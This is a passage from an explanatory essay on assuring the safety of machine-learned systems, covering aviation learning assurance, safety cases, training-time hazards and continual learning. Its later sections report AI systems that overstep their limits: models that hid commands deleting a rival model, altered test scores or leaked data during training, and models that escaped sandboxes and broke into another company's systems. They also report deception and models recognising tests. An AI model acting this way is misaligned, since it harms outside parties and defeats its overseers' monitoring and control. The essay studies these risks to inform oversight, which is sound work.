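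This example shows how a team can follow a careful process and still accept an unsafe system. The method did at least require the team to write down both the requirement and the measurement, so a reader can see that they do not match. Another weakness, common in robot training, is that the training and all the tests took place in the same simulator. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

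### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to trained models learning assurance. EASA's definition is essentially that the maker takes planned and systematic steps to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote the definition in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

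EASA needed a new approach partly because a standard measure of software testing gives testers almost no information about a neural network. Testers of aircraft software check how much of the code their tests have run, but every unit in a neural network takes some part in every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Aviation Today (2021) reports that EASA wanted to shift attention to the data and the learning, and saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on unseen data.

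Engineers usually draw the development of a critical system as a V. The left arm goes down from the requirements for the whole system to those for each part, and the right arm goes back up through tests of the parts to tests of the whole. EASA adds another V for learning, which makes a W. *CoDANN II* (2021), EASA's report with the company Daedalean, shows the added steps. The maker prepares the data, plans the learning, trains the model and verifies the learning process. It then puts the model into the form that will run on the aircraft, verifies that version, and has the data and learning checked independently before returning to the original requirements.

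The conversion step would matter for the robot guide too. A large computer trains the policy, but a small processor on the robot runs it, perhaps with rounded numbers. EASA expects the maker to show that the conversion has not made the model worse, and to keep documents that trace each version from the raw data through the training runs to the model on board. If a robot guide received one more night of training after its tests, as in the example of the hesitant robot, it would no longer match its documents.

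Another objective is a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives a simple one. If testers draw n crossings independently from the conditions of use, the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With 15,000 crossings, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at most one percentage point higher than the observed rate. The limit applies only to the mix of crossings they drew from, so if that mix contained no rain, the limit does not cover crossings in rain. For this reason, it was sensible for MLEAP, a research project for EASA, to study both how to show that data are representative and how to guarantee performance on new inputs.

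EASA gives the training process less weight than the term "learning assurance" suggests. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA prefers makers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the frozen model. A maker that wants credit for its training process must also qualify its training tools. EASA has said that it will at first accept learned components only if they were trained by supervised learning before entering service, and only outside the two most critical software levels, so a well-documented training process is not yet enough to get a model into an aircraft's most critical functions.

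In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a more practical approach, starting with individual applications. Collins Aerospace submitted a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a low-risk function because the pilot decides. The company described the training data and procedure as well as the test results.

EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, and the American organisation SAE International are behind schedule on a joint standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. A draft went out for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists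 the document as a draft.

Even once the standard is published, the maker of a robot guide could use only part of it, because it has gaps on reinforcement learning. The group plans a separate report on those gaps, due in June 2027. EASA (2026) has also proposed a third issue of its guidance, which covers reinforcement learning and was open for comment until August.

Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, a document on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024. It covers the development of learned components, including their data and training, and the safety argument for them. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a form of guidance that ISO can publish before it has agreed a full standard.

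### Claims about the training process

The safety case templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote at the consultancy Adelard require the maker to defend a claim about the training process. Their example is a camera-based sensor that learned to recognise objects. Confidence in the sensor comes partly from real and simulated trials and partly from how the maker developed it. The development evidence can provide a starting belief, which the trials then update, much like the prior in the calculations for the conventional robot guide. Bloomfield and colleagues say that justifying this combination of evidence is "extremely important and technically challenging".

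The claim about training is that the maker defined an adequate process, competent staff followed it, and it produced the right results. An assessor can check the first two parts against plans, staff records and logs. The third part concerns the model itself, so process evidence alone cannot establish the whole claim.

The template then lists reasons to doubt the claim, called defeaters. One is over-training, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Another is too little variety in an ensemble, a group of models whose answers the system combines. The third is a poor division of the data between training and validation. The template suggests a remedy for each, such as designing a test that would expose over-training.

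These doubts fit a sensor that learned from labelled pictures. An assessor of the robot guide would have to add the doubts that the policy may have exploited the reward, that the simulator may differ from the street, and that another training run might have produced a different policy. The template allows for these additions because the maker has to justify its claim that the list of doubts is complete enough.

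D'Amour and colleagues found differences between runs of the same training process. This is a serious objection to any claim about a training process, because following the process correctly proves little about the one model on sale. The maker has to test that model, but it can also repeat the process to measure how consistent it is. If 300 runs all produced policies that passed the same tests, the maker could be 95 per cent confident that the process produces a failing policy less than 1 per cent of the time. For a policy like Milo's, which trained in about ten minutes, 300 runs would take about 50 hours of computing. For a large language model, even a few runs would usually cost too much.

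A related method is for developers to write a "training story", which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in *How Do We Become Confident in the Safety of a Machine Learning System?* (2021). The story includes a training goal, which describes how the finished model should work internally and why such a model would be safe, and a training rationale, which explains why the training should produce that model and not another.

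For the robot guide, the goal might be a policy that estimates when each vehicle will arrive and steps off only if there is time to cross. A policy that follows other pedestrians into the road could earn almost as much reward in a simulator where pedestrians always cross safely. The rationale would have to explain what prevented the robot from learning that policy instead. One explanation might be that many simulated pedestrians crossed recklessly and the robot lost reward when it followed them. If the training record contains no such pedestrians, the assessor has found a gap in the rationale.

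Nobody can yet read most neural networks well enough to confirm that they work as the goal describes, but the story can still lead to a test. Testers can have an actor step out in front of a simulated car and see whether the robot follows. The goal and the rival explanation predict different behaviour there, but the same behaviour on most ordinary crossings.

Anisetti and colleagues tried out their joint check of data, training process and model on a program meant to detect malicious software even when attackers disguise it. The data passed, because a search found no examples that an attacker had planted. The process failed, because the developers had used neither of two techniques that make a model harder to fool. The model also failed, because it detected none of the disguised software and had to detect more than 95 per cent.

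Testing the model would have been enough to refuse this certificate, as Anisetti and colleagues partly concede. They reply that the failed process explains why the model failed. The developer then knows what to change, but this does not show that checking the process improves the certification decision. A model that passed the test but failed in use because of something in its training would be a more informative example. Their scheme also lets a certifier award separate certificates for the data, the process and the model. This could mislead buyers, since the malware detector would have qualified for a data certificate while missing every disguised attack. The same caution applies to schemes that cover only the process, such as the one from the French testing laboratory LNE, which *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes as a quality standard for machine learning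 processes.

### One claim in full: night crossings in rain

The maker of the robot guide might claim in its safety case that "the training data cover night crossings in rain". The claim matters because wet roads reflect headlights, drops on the lens blur the image and cars take longer to stop. But it is too vague to check until someone defines "cover". The figures that follow are invented.

The robot made two million simulated crossings in training, 20 per cent of them at night and 10 per cent in rain. Those totals do not show whether any crossing took place at night in rain, since the developers might have added rain only to daytime scenes. If the simulator chose light and weather independently, about 2 per cent of the crossings, or 40,000, combined the two conditions.

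The maker then divides these crossings by street lighting (lit or unlit), rain (light or heavy), five types of crossing and six traffic situations. This gives 2 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 120 combinations, averaging 333 crossings each. The maker defines coverage as at least 200 crossings in every combination. In the log, 110 combinations meet this requirement and ten have no crossings. All ten involve a cyclist in heavy rain, on lit and unlit streets, because the simulator removes cyclists when the rain is heavy. The claim is false as it stands, so the maker can either correct the simulator and train the policy again, or exclude those conditions from the claim and from the robot's permitted use.

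Even if the maker fills the gap, the number of crossings can mislead. A robot that learned early on to stay at the kerb whenever it rained would go through 40,000 rainy nights without much practice at crossing. The assessor should therefore ask how often the robot stepped off the kerb. The log must also belong to the run that produced the policy on sale. The other evidence follows the four properties from AMLAS:

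| Property | Evidence in the training record | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Simulated images compared with recordings from the robot's own camera on wet streets at night | Real glare and drops on the lens may vary more than the recordings |
| Completeness | Number of crossings in each of the 120 combinations | The categories may hide gaps, such as spray from a lorry |
| Balance | Number of steps off the kerb in each combination | Rare conditions have little effect on the total reward |
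| Accuracy | Simulated stopping distances compared with measurements on wet roads | The measured cars may have had better tyres than many on the street |

The doubt about balance is easy to underestimate. If the policy makes a dangerous decision on 5 per cent of rainy night crossings, and those are 2 per cent of all crossings, those decisions add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall failure rate. The developers might not notice this on a graph of average reward. So the robot might not have learned to cross safely on rainy nights, even if the training data covered them very well.

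Only a test of the finished robot can settle that. The verification team could use a closed street with sprinklers and street lamps it can switch off, a weighted trolley in place of the user, and foam cars and bicycles on towing cables. It would vary the speed and distance of the vehicles without telling the developers the values, and record every time the robot stepped off the kerb with too little time to cross. It should repeat part of the test on a dry night to see whether the rain makes a difference.

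By the 3/p rule, 3,000 trials without a dangerous decision would show with 95 per cent confidence that the policy's rate of dangerous decisions is below one in 1,000 under these conditions. At 40 trials an hour, that takes 75 hours, or ten nights of seven and a half hours. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 1,000 such nights. The maker could run the extra trials in the simulator, but it should first replay the 3,000 street trials there and check that the robot makes the same decisions.

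The training record affects what the assessor does with the test result. If the robot fails even though its training included many rainy nights, the likely causes are the reward or the simulated rain, and more of the same data may not help. If it passes without having practised in rain at night, the result still counts, but the assessor has less reason to expect it to pass at types of crossing that the test left out, and should ask for a larger test.

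### Layers of defence around the policy

Bloomfield and Rushby, who prefer to surround a learned component with guards, would give this training evidence little weight. Good data and careful training can make a component more reliable, but in their view cannot justify a claim that its failures will stay below some limit, because nobody understands the component well enough. They call the attempt to justify trust in the component itself the trustworthiness perspective, and their own approach the dependability perspective.

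The night-rain claim suits their approach well. A simple rain sensor and a light meter, with a few lines of conventional code, could stop the robot from crossing in heavy rain after dark. Engineers can analyse that guard completely, so the maker would no longer need to prove anything about training for those conditions. The drawback is that the user would have to find another way home in the rain.

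Many guards cannot be so simple. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is hard to build guards for vehicles without using learning to perceive the surroundings, and conclude that both perspectives are needed. They propose guards that may use learned perception, surrounded by simpler guards, with conventional ones at the outermost layer. If a learned network in the guard has to recognise unlit cyclists, the assessor will want to know whether its training included any. Training evidence then only has to help show that a component fails no more than, say, once in 1,000 times, while the layers together provide the rest of the required reliability.

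The two approaches are easier to combine than Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism might suggest. Bloomfield co-wrote both works, and Adelard's templates include one for the learned sensor and one for a safety monitor with guards. AMLAS also allows a lighter burden on the learned component where conventional parts back it up. The disagreement is about how much weight to give the training evidence. For a function that could kill someone, Bloomfield and Rushby have the better argument until someone shows that such evidence predicts failures.

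### Whether the methods reduce failures

There appears to be no study showing that assessing a system's training makes the system safer. The published work mostly shows that engineers can apply the methods to one system. Imrie and colleagues took a simulated vehicle through five of their six stages and found a weakness, but did not train another vehicle without the method for comparison. Anisetti and colleagues examined one malware detector. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies an EASA-aligned framework to a collision-avoidance system and reports a more detailed description of the operating conditions than others had produced. More detail may help engineers find hazards, but it is not a measure of safety.

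The same gap left the older dispute over ordinary software unresolved, but researchers could close it more easily for learned policies. They could ask 20 teams to train a street-crossing policy in the same simulator, with ten teams chosen at random to follow AMLAS, and then test all 20 policies on the same hidden crossings. The simulator could run enough crossings to produce many failures at little cost. The main expense would be the teams' time, and both groups would need the same amount so that any difference came from the method and not from extra work.

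## When training itself can do harm

An experiment like that would put nobody at risk, because all 20 policies would be trained and tested in a simulator. Other systems learn where their mistakes have real effects, such as on a factory floor or on a computer connected to the internet. Their training needs to be assessed for hazards, regardless of how the finished systems perform in tests.

A test of the finished robot guide covers only the settings it has at release. During training, the robot also acts with thousands of earlier settings, most of which are worse.

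### People who teach robots

Factories traditionally protected workers by putting a barrier between them and the robots, so assessors mainly had to check that the barrier worked. Eder and colleagues point out that a worker who teaches a robot by showing it a task cannot stay behind a barrier. The worker has to be close to a robot that has not yet learned how to move.

A robot that learns from a safe demonstration may still act unsafely when it attempts the task. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned from a person's demonstration how to swing up a pendulum. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because their hands and grips differed. An assessor who had approved the person's movements would have had to assess the robot's separately.

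One safeguard is to begin training in simulation, which keeps people away from the robot while it makes most of its mistakes. But if the robot will work with people, the simulator also needs a realistic model of how they get tired and distracted and differ from one another. Eder and colleagues describe setups in which a real person works in virtual reality with a simulated robot. These let engineers study how a tired worker behaves without putting the worker within a real robot's reach.

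Engineers can also limit which actions the robot tries. Eder and colleagues describe earlier research in which a human teacher directed a learning robot to a particular object. The robot then tried only actions involving that object, learned better and had fewer failed trials. Eder and colleagues suggest steering a robot towards safe actions in the same way, but note that engineers still need a method for turning safety requirements into rules that can guide learning. Simple limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from the teacher, are easier to set.

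Another safeguard is a supervisor that can stop the machine, either a person with a button or a runtime monitor that blocks unsafe actions, as Milo's filter does. The monitor has an easier task than a pre-release assessor because it has to check only what the robot is doing now, not everything it might ever do.

A supervisor with a stop button may still need the other safeguards, such as a speed limit, to protect the volunteer. Suppose the robot guide is training on a real street, half a metre from the kerb and heading towards the road, and the supervisor takes one second to react. At one metre per second, the robot would be half a metre into the road before it began to stop. At 0.3 metres per second, it would still be on the pavement.

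### Language models that run code as they learn

Training a language model can do damage, even though the model has no body, if a computer runs the programs it writes. In reinforcement learning on programming problems, the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the reward depends on whether the output is correct. If the program also deletes a file, the deletion happens before the reward is calculated.

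Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, studied whether models do such things without being rewarded for them, which distinguishes their subject from reward hacking. They gave eight models ordinary programming problems and changed only the system prompt, the instructions and background a model receives before its task. They wrote 108 prompts, 36 for each of three levels of risk. At the lowest level the prompt told the model to do something harmful, at the middle level it hinted at this, and at the highest it gave only background information.

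In one scenario, a developer feared that another team's new model would make his achievements worthless, and the prompt mentioned where that model was stored. The model being trained solved its programming problem and hid in its solution a command that deleted the other team's model. Other harmful actions included changing recorded test scores, filling up the computer's memory and sending confidential data to an outside server.

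Each prompt counted as 1 if at least one harmful action occurred during the training run and as 0 if none did. The researchers then averaged the results:

| Content of the system prompt | Score of Llama-3.1-8B | Scores of the other seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to do something harmful | 100% | 20.8% to 91.7% |
| Hint | 85.6% | 5.8% to 49.4% |
| Background information only | 74.4% | 3.3% to 29.2% |

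A run scored 1 if it contained even one harmful program, so the 74.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, does not mean that three quarters of its programs were harmful. This is a reasonable way to measure a hazard, since one deletion can destroy a model, but it makes the behaviour look more common than it was.

The researchers also ran a longer training run in which the prompt told Llama to leak data, and tracked how often it wrote harmful programs. When the reward depended only on correct code, the share of harmful programs fell quickly but did not reach zero. Llama tended to write harmful code instead of a solution, so it lost the reward. A more capable model might write both and keep the reward. When the researchers added a reward for following instructions, the share rose during training. An assessor could check for this combination of rewards before training begins.

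The experiment used small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote the scenarios to elicit harmful behaviour. Zhang and colleagues expect such behaviour to occur only sporadically under current practice. The scores are therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary training runs cause damage.

The low scores are not very reassuring either. The two lowest, 3.3 and 5.8 per cent, came from models that reason before answering, and these mostly ignored the system prompt and concentrated on the programming problem. When the researchers put the same background information in a file that the models had to find and read themselves, the scores rose to 84.2 and 69.2 per cent. In the first test, the models seem to have paid little attention to the temptation rather than resisted it.

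The usual protection is a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running the model's programs. Zhang and colleagues note that some sandboxes allow network access by default, and that several publicly available training programs use no sandbox at all. Developers may also loosen a sandbox on purpose so that the model can learn to use tools.

Even a good sandbox can fail over a very large number of trials. Suppose a model tries to get round its network restrictions in one training episode in 2,000, the rate Anthropic found for Mythos Preview. In a million episodes, it would make about 500 attempts. If the sandbox stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. The chance would be higher if the model learned which attempts came closest to working.

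### Escapes during evaluation and training in 2026

The best-known incident of 2026 happened outside training in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they did so autonomously during safety testing. The break-in shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but not that trial-and-error learning was the cause, since a model's settings are normally fixed during testing.

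An incident on 20 September happened during a training run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press account of OpenAI's disclosures, a model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. This gave it limited internet access. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that the model used this access to query a public chatbot. A simulated street would have contained any mistake by the robot guide, but this training environment failed to contain the model.

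Two other events belong to different stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use of a model built for long tasks. Tests before deployment had missed these failures, and OpenAI paused access to the model, then partly restored it. In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its permissions. This was an ordinary use of product evidence, and the company said the pause in training had not affected this model.

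People outside the company had more at stake in the July and September incidents than the word "training" suggests. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, unlike a volunteer who walks with an unfinished robot guide and can let go of the handle. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI treats its reinforcement learning as something that must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a developer should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some risk if the possible damage were limited and the company could pay for it, but not if the damage were unlimited.

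### The pauses and where they stand

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research whenever they could execute code or reach the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while the company trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also responding to preliminary evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks.

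After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes training its most advanced models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

Anthropic also decided to delay the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press report of 1 December. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, so the delay is not evidence that its training had caused harm.

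A pause gives engineers time to repair a sandbox, but it does not settle when training is safe enough to resume. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a rule under which companies would be required to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. OpenAI would measure ability partly by how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that this measure is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

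### A safety case for a training run

OpenAI had made a more detailed proposal on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper calls for structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. "Frontier" here means at the level of the most capable models.

When training itself can do harm, the usual purpose of a safety case changes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that purpose to a system's deployment, though *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended safety cases to development, including training. In the AMLAS method, the training data and logs support a claim about the finished model. Here the claim would be that the training run itself will not cause unacceptable harm before it ends.

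The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what OpenAI wants such a case to cover, and most of it has a counterpart in the training of a robot guide on a real street:

| Part of the case | OpenAI's proposal | Counterpart for the robot guide |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and reward | Check data and graders so that cheating does not earn a reward | Check that the robot gains nothing by stepping out early |
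| Containment | Use saved versions of the model to look for ways out of the sandbox | Close the street and try to make the robot leave the closed area |
| Monitoring | Detect harmful actions live, alert a person on duty and pause the run | Have a supervisor watch and stop the robot |
| Records | Store transcripts so that nobody can alter them | Keep recordings of every crossing |

Under the proposal, developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of recognition that blocks the run. They would hide the model's written reasoning from the automatic graders to avoid repeating the errors that Anthropic and OpenAI made earlier. These measures help developers assess the finished model as well as keep the run safe.

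Several senior managers would judge the safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

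All of these judges work for the company that wants the run to continue. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that approval does not depend on one level of management. According to OpenAI's November description, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Giving several people a veto protects against one careless manager, but much less against commercial pressure that affects them all.

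thezvi also wants an attempt at a harmful action to count as an incident even if the sandbox stops it. That seems right. Under the invented figures above, the sandbox would block hundreds of attempts for each escape, so developers who counted only escapes would throw away most of their evidence about the risk.

More fundamentally, the managers have to judge the run before they know what the model will become. Tests of the latest checkpoint cover only the current model, which further training is meant to make more capable. OpenAI addresses this partly by using smaller runs and holding reviews at each stage. It calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. thezvi considers the list an improvement but doubts that completing it would make a sufficiently advanced system safe to train.

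BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Engineers had built the system with that incident in mind, so this result is not surprising. The September incident was a fairer test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

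OpenAI can also stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家, so detection and review take much longer than the stop. Eighteen minutes was short compared with the 30 hours before the July break-in, but a faster attack could be over in that time. The sandbox still has to prevent escapes, because the monitoring only limits the damage after one.

### When developers test, and when outsiders do

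Developers' own policies already include tests during training. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares three companies' policies and finds that they typically schedule tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. The policies also set conditions under which the developer would halt development.

What a developer must do after a test can still depend on whether it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the High level of capability. It also requires safeguards during development, but only for a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks of models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, of models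 it uses internally that might evade oversight. It does not seem to cover a model that is still in training and not yet used by anyone.

Outside testers usually come in just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already," he wrote in a post quoted by Axios. Some other evaluators agree that outsiders should test during training. Apollo would gain work from this change, but incidents have occurred in both settings he named, the July break-in during an internal evaluation and the September escape during training. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which offers advice rather than requirements, also warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

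Governments and companies have begun to recognise that training itself can do harm. Six American companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that calls for internal controls during both training and deployment, and for an outside party to assess those controls. The commitments are voluntary and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, hardly go beyond what leading developers had already promised.

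One objection to doing more during training is that it is expensive and slow. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, and says that its stricter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that takes such measures alone may lose ground to a less careful competitor. InfoCom reports that OpenAI raised this concern about its own pause, because it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The competitive disadvantage is a good reason to set common rules, but a poor reason to let people outside the company bear the risk of harm from training.

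Outside tests would add to the expense. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks for testing, and often share one connection to the model with limited use. To build a harder test of hacking ability, one company would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Repeating such tests at every checkpoint would multiply these problems.

The delay would be shorter if outsiders tested a copy of a checkpoint while training continued, and the developer stopped only if the testers found something serious. But the model could change before the tests were finished, so this would suit a slow run better than one in which abilities change within days. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer would have to pause training until the results were in.

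Secrecy may be harder to overcome, because someone who tests a half-trained model learns what a company is building long before its competitors do. The company can also refuse access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary. Testers may therefore hesitate to recommend stopping an expensive run. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could reduce the risk of leaks, but the evaluators would still depend on the companies for access.

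More testing during training also creates more chances for harm, because testing a model's hacking ability involves having it hack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a safety test at the time. Outside testers therefore need the same containment as the developer, so they would probably have to work inside the developer's sandbox.

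## Systems that go on learning after release

In continual learning, a system keeps adjusting its settings while people use it. Its training therefore has no end, whereas testers who work during an ordinary training run can expect it to finish. An assessor can test only the version that exists on the day of the test.

### How a tested robot becomes a different one

Suppose the robot guide passes its tests and, at release, steps off the kerb only if no vehicle will arrive within ten seconds. Its new owner is impatient and is happy to cross when the nearest car is six seconds away. Whenever the robot waits for a longer gap, she pushes the handle forward, and the robot treats the push as a correction. Assume that each crossing moves the shortest gap it accepts by 0.2 per cent of the remaining distance to six seconds. After n crossings that gap is 6 + 4 × 0.998ⁿ seconds. With 20 crossings a day,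 it shrinks like this:

| Time since release | Crossings | Shortest gap the robot accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.0 seconds |
| 1 week | 140 | 9.0 seconds |
| 4 weeks | 560 | 7.3 seconds |
| 12 weeks | 1,680 | 6.1 seconds |

If the owner needs eight seconds to cross her street, after about 17 days the robot may lead her out with too little time to reach the other side. No single adjustment exceeds 0.008 seconds, and the gap it accepts never shrinks by more than about 0.16 seconds in a day, so an engineer who compared each version with the previous day's would see little reason to worry.

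Engineers call this gradual change drift. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a system that runs for a long time without a reset has more time to drift from its design, and that feedback from its surroundings can reinforce behaviour nobody intended. The owner in the example means no harm. Most of her early crossings go well, so the robot receives steady approval and no sign of the danger until a car comes too close.

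Learning can also remove skills. A neural network tends to overwrite old knowledge when it learns something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the owner moves to a village without trams, the robot might gradually forget what it had learned about trams over a year of village walks. Tests on her current routes would not reveal the loss, and she might discover it on her next trip to the city.

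Robots that share what they learn can pass such changes on. Kolhar warns that one compromised robot in a fleet that shares updates can submit a manipulated update, or one that causes misbehaviour only when a particular trigger appears. If the maker averages the updates from 1,000 robots, one impatient owner has little effect on the result. But someone who tampers with a robot can make it send an update 1,000 times too large, so the maker also has to limit how much each robot can contribute.

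The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) extends the argument to language models, using a hypothetical programming assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators establish that CodeBot refuses to write malicious software. Users then object to some refusals, often for good reasons, because they test security for a living. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies its users, it learns to give way to these objections and refuses less often. It may also pick up hacking techniques from legitimate researchers, or learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test. After enough of this learning, the evaluators' report no longer describes how CodeBot behaves.

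These are scenarios, and the Initiative offers no measurements of how fast a real model would drift. Its central point still holds, because testing one version does not test the next. How quickly a test result goes out of date depends on the system. If the owner's pushes could never bring the robot's gap below 9.5 seconds, the original test might remain a good guide for years.

### Frozen models with a memory

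Most language models in use do not learn after release. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then release it, with new versions at intervals, and that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models. In a December 2024 article on new American guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that the medical devices with AI then on the market were also "locked", so their algorithms could not change over time.

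Many language models use records of earlier conversations or look things up in stored documents. The Initiative distinguishes this from continual learning because the model's weights stay the same. If a stored document causes harm, someone can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights.

That is a good reason to treat the two differently when something needs repair, but it matters less for testing. A frozen robot guide with a stored note that its owner prefers short gaps could step off the kerb as early as a robot that had changed its settings. An assessor who tested it with an empty memory would not be testing the system the owner now has, so the memory has to count as part of the system. The memory is easier to examine than a network, because the assessor can read the notes and test the robot with the worst ones an owner could cause it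 to store.

### Freezing the system and testing each new version

Switching off learning, with strict limits on what the system may remember, keeps the tested version in use. But the robot then makes the same mistake however often its owner corrects it, and it cannot adapt to her pace.

A frozen system can also become unsafe because its hardware or surroundings change. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), expect both an autonomous system and its environment to move beyond the conditions under which the system was certified. For example, a robot's camera lens may get scratched, or the city may buy electric buses that accelerate faster than any vehicle in the training data. The robot's test results then no longer apply, even though its settings have not changed.

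The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. For learned AI, the maker may collect data in service and train an improved version, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The FAA notes that this limits how often the maker can update. The FAA deals with changes in the environment through its existing programme for monitoring aircraft in service.

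For the robot guide, the delay depends on how many versions must be tested. A limit of one failure in 100,000 corresponds to 300,000 simulated crossings without a failure. If each crossing takes 20 seconds of computing, 1,000 simulations running in parallel would finish in 100 minutes. The maker could therefore test one shared update every night, as far as the simulator can be trusted. But if each of 1,000 robots adapts to its own user, testing every version once on the same computers would take 69 days.

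Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. A robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5 per cent chance of passing this test. If the updating program produces an equally bad version every night, the chance that at least one passes within 14 nights is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent. An assessor who saw only the successful test would not know about the earlier failures, and so also needs the record of rejected versions.

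The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises the related concern that a model that learns during testing may learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safer. Even if the robot does not learn during a test, a maker that discards every failing version selects for success on the particular crossings used in the test. Using new test crossings for each version reduces the problem but makes more work for the testers.

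### Changes that the regulator approves in advance

A regulator can avoid reviewing every version by agreeing beforehand on what may change. Since December 2022, American law has allowed makers of medical devices to seek such agreement through a predetermined change control plan, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application, even if they would otherwise require one.

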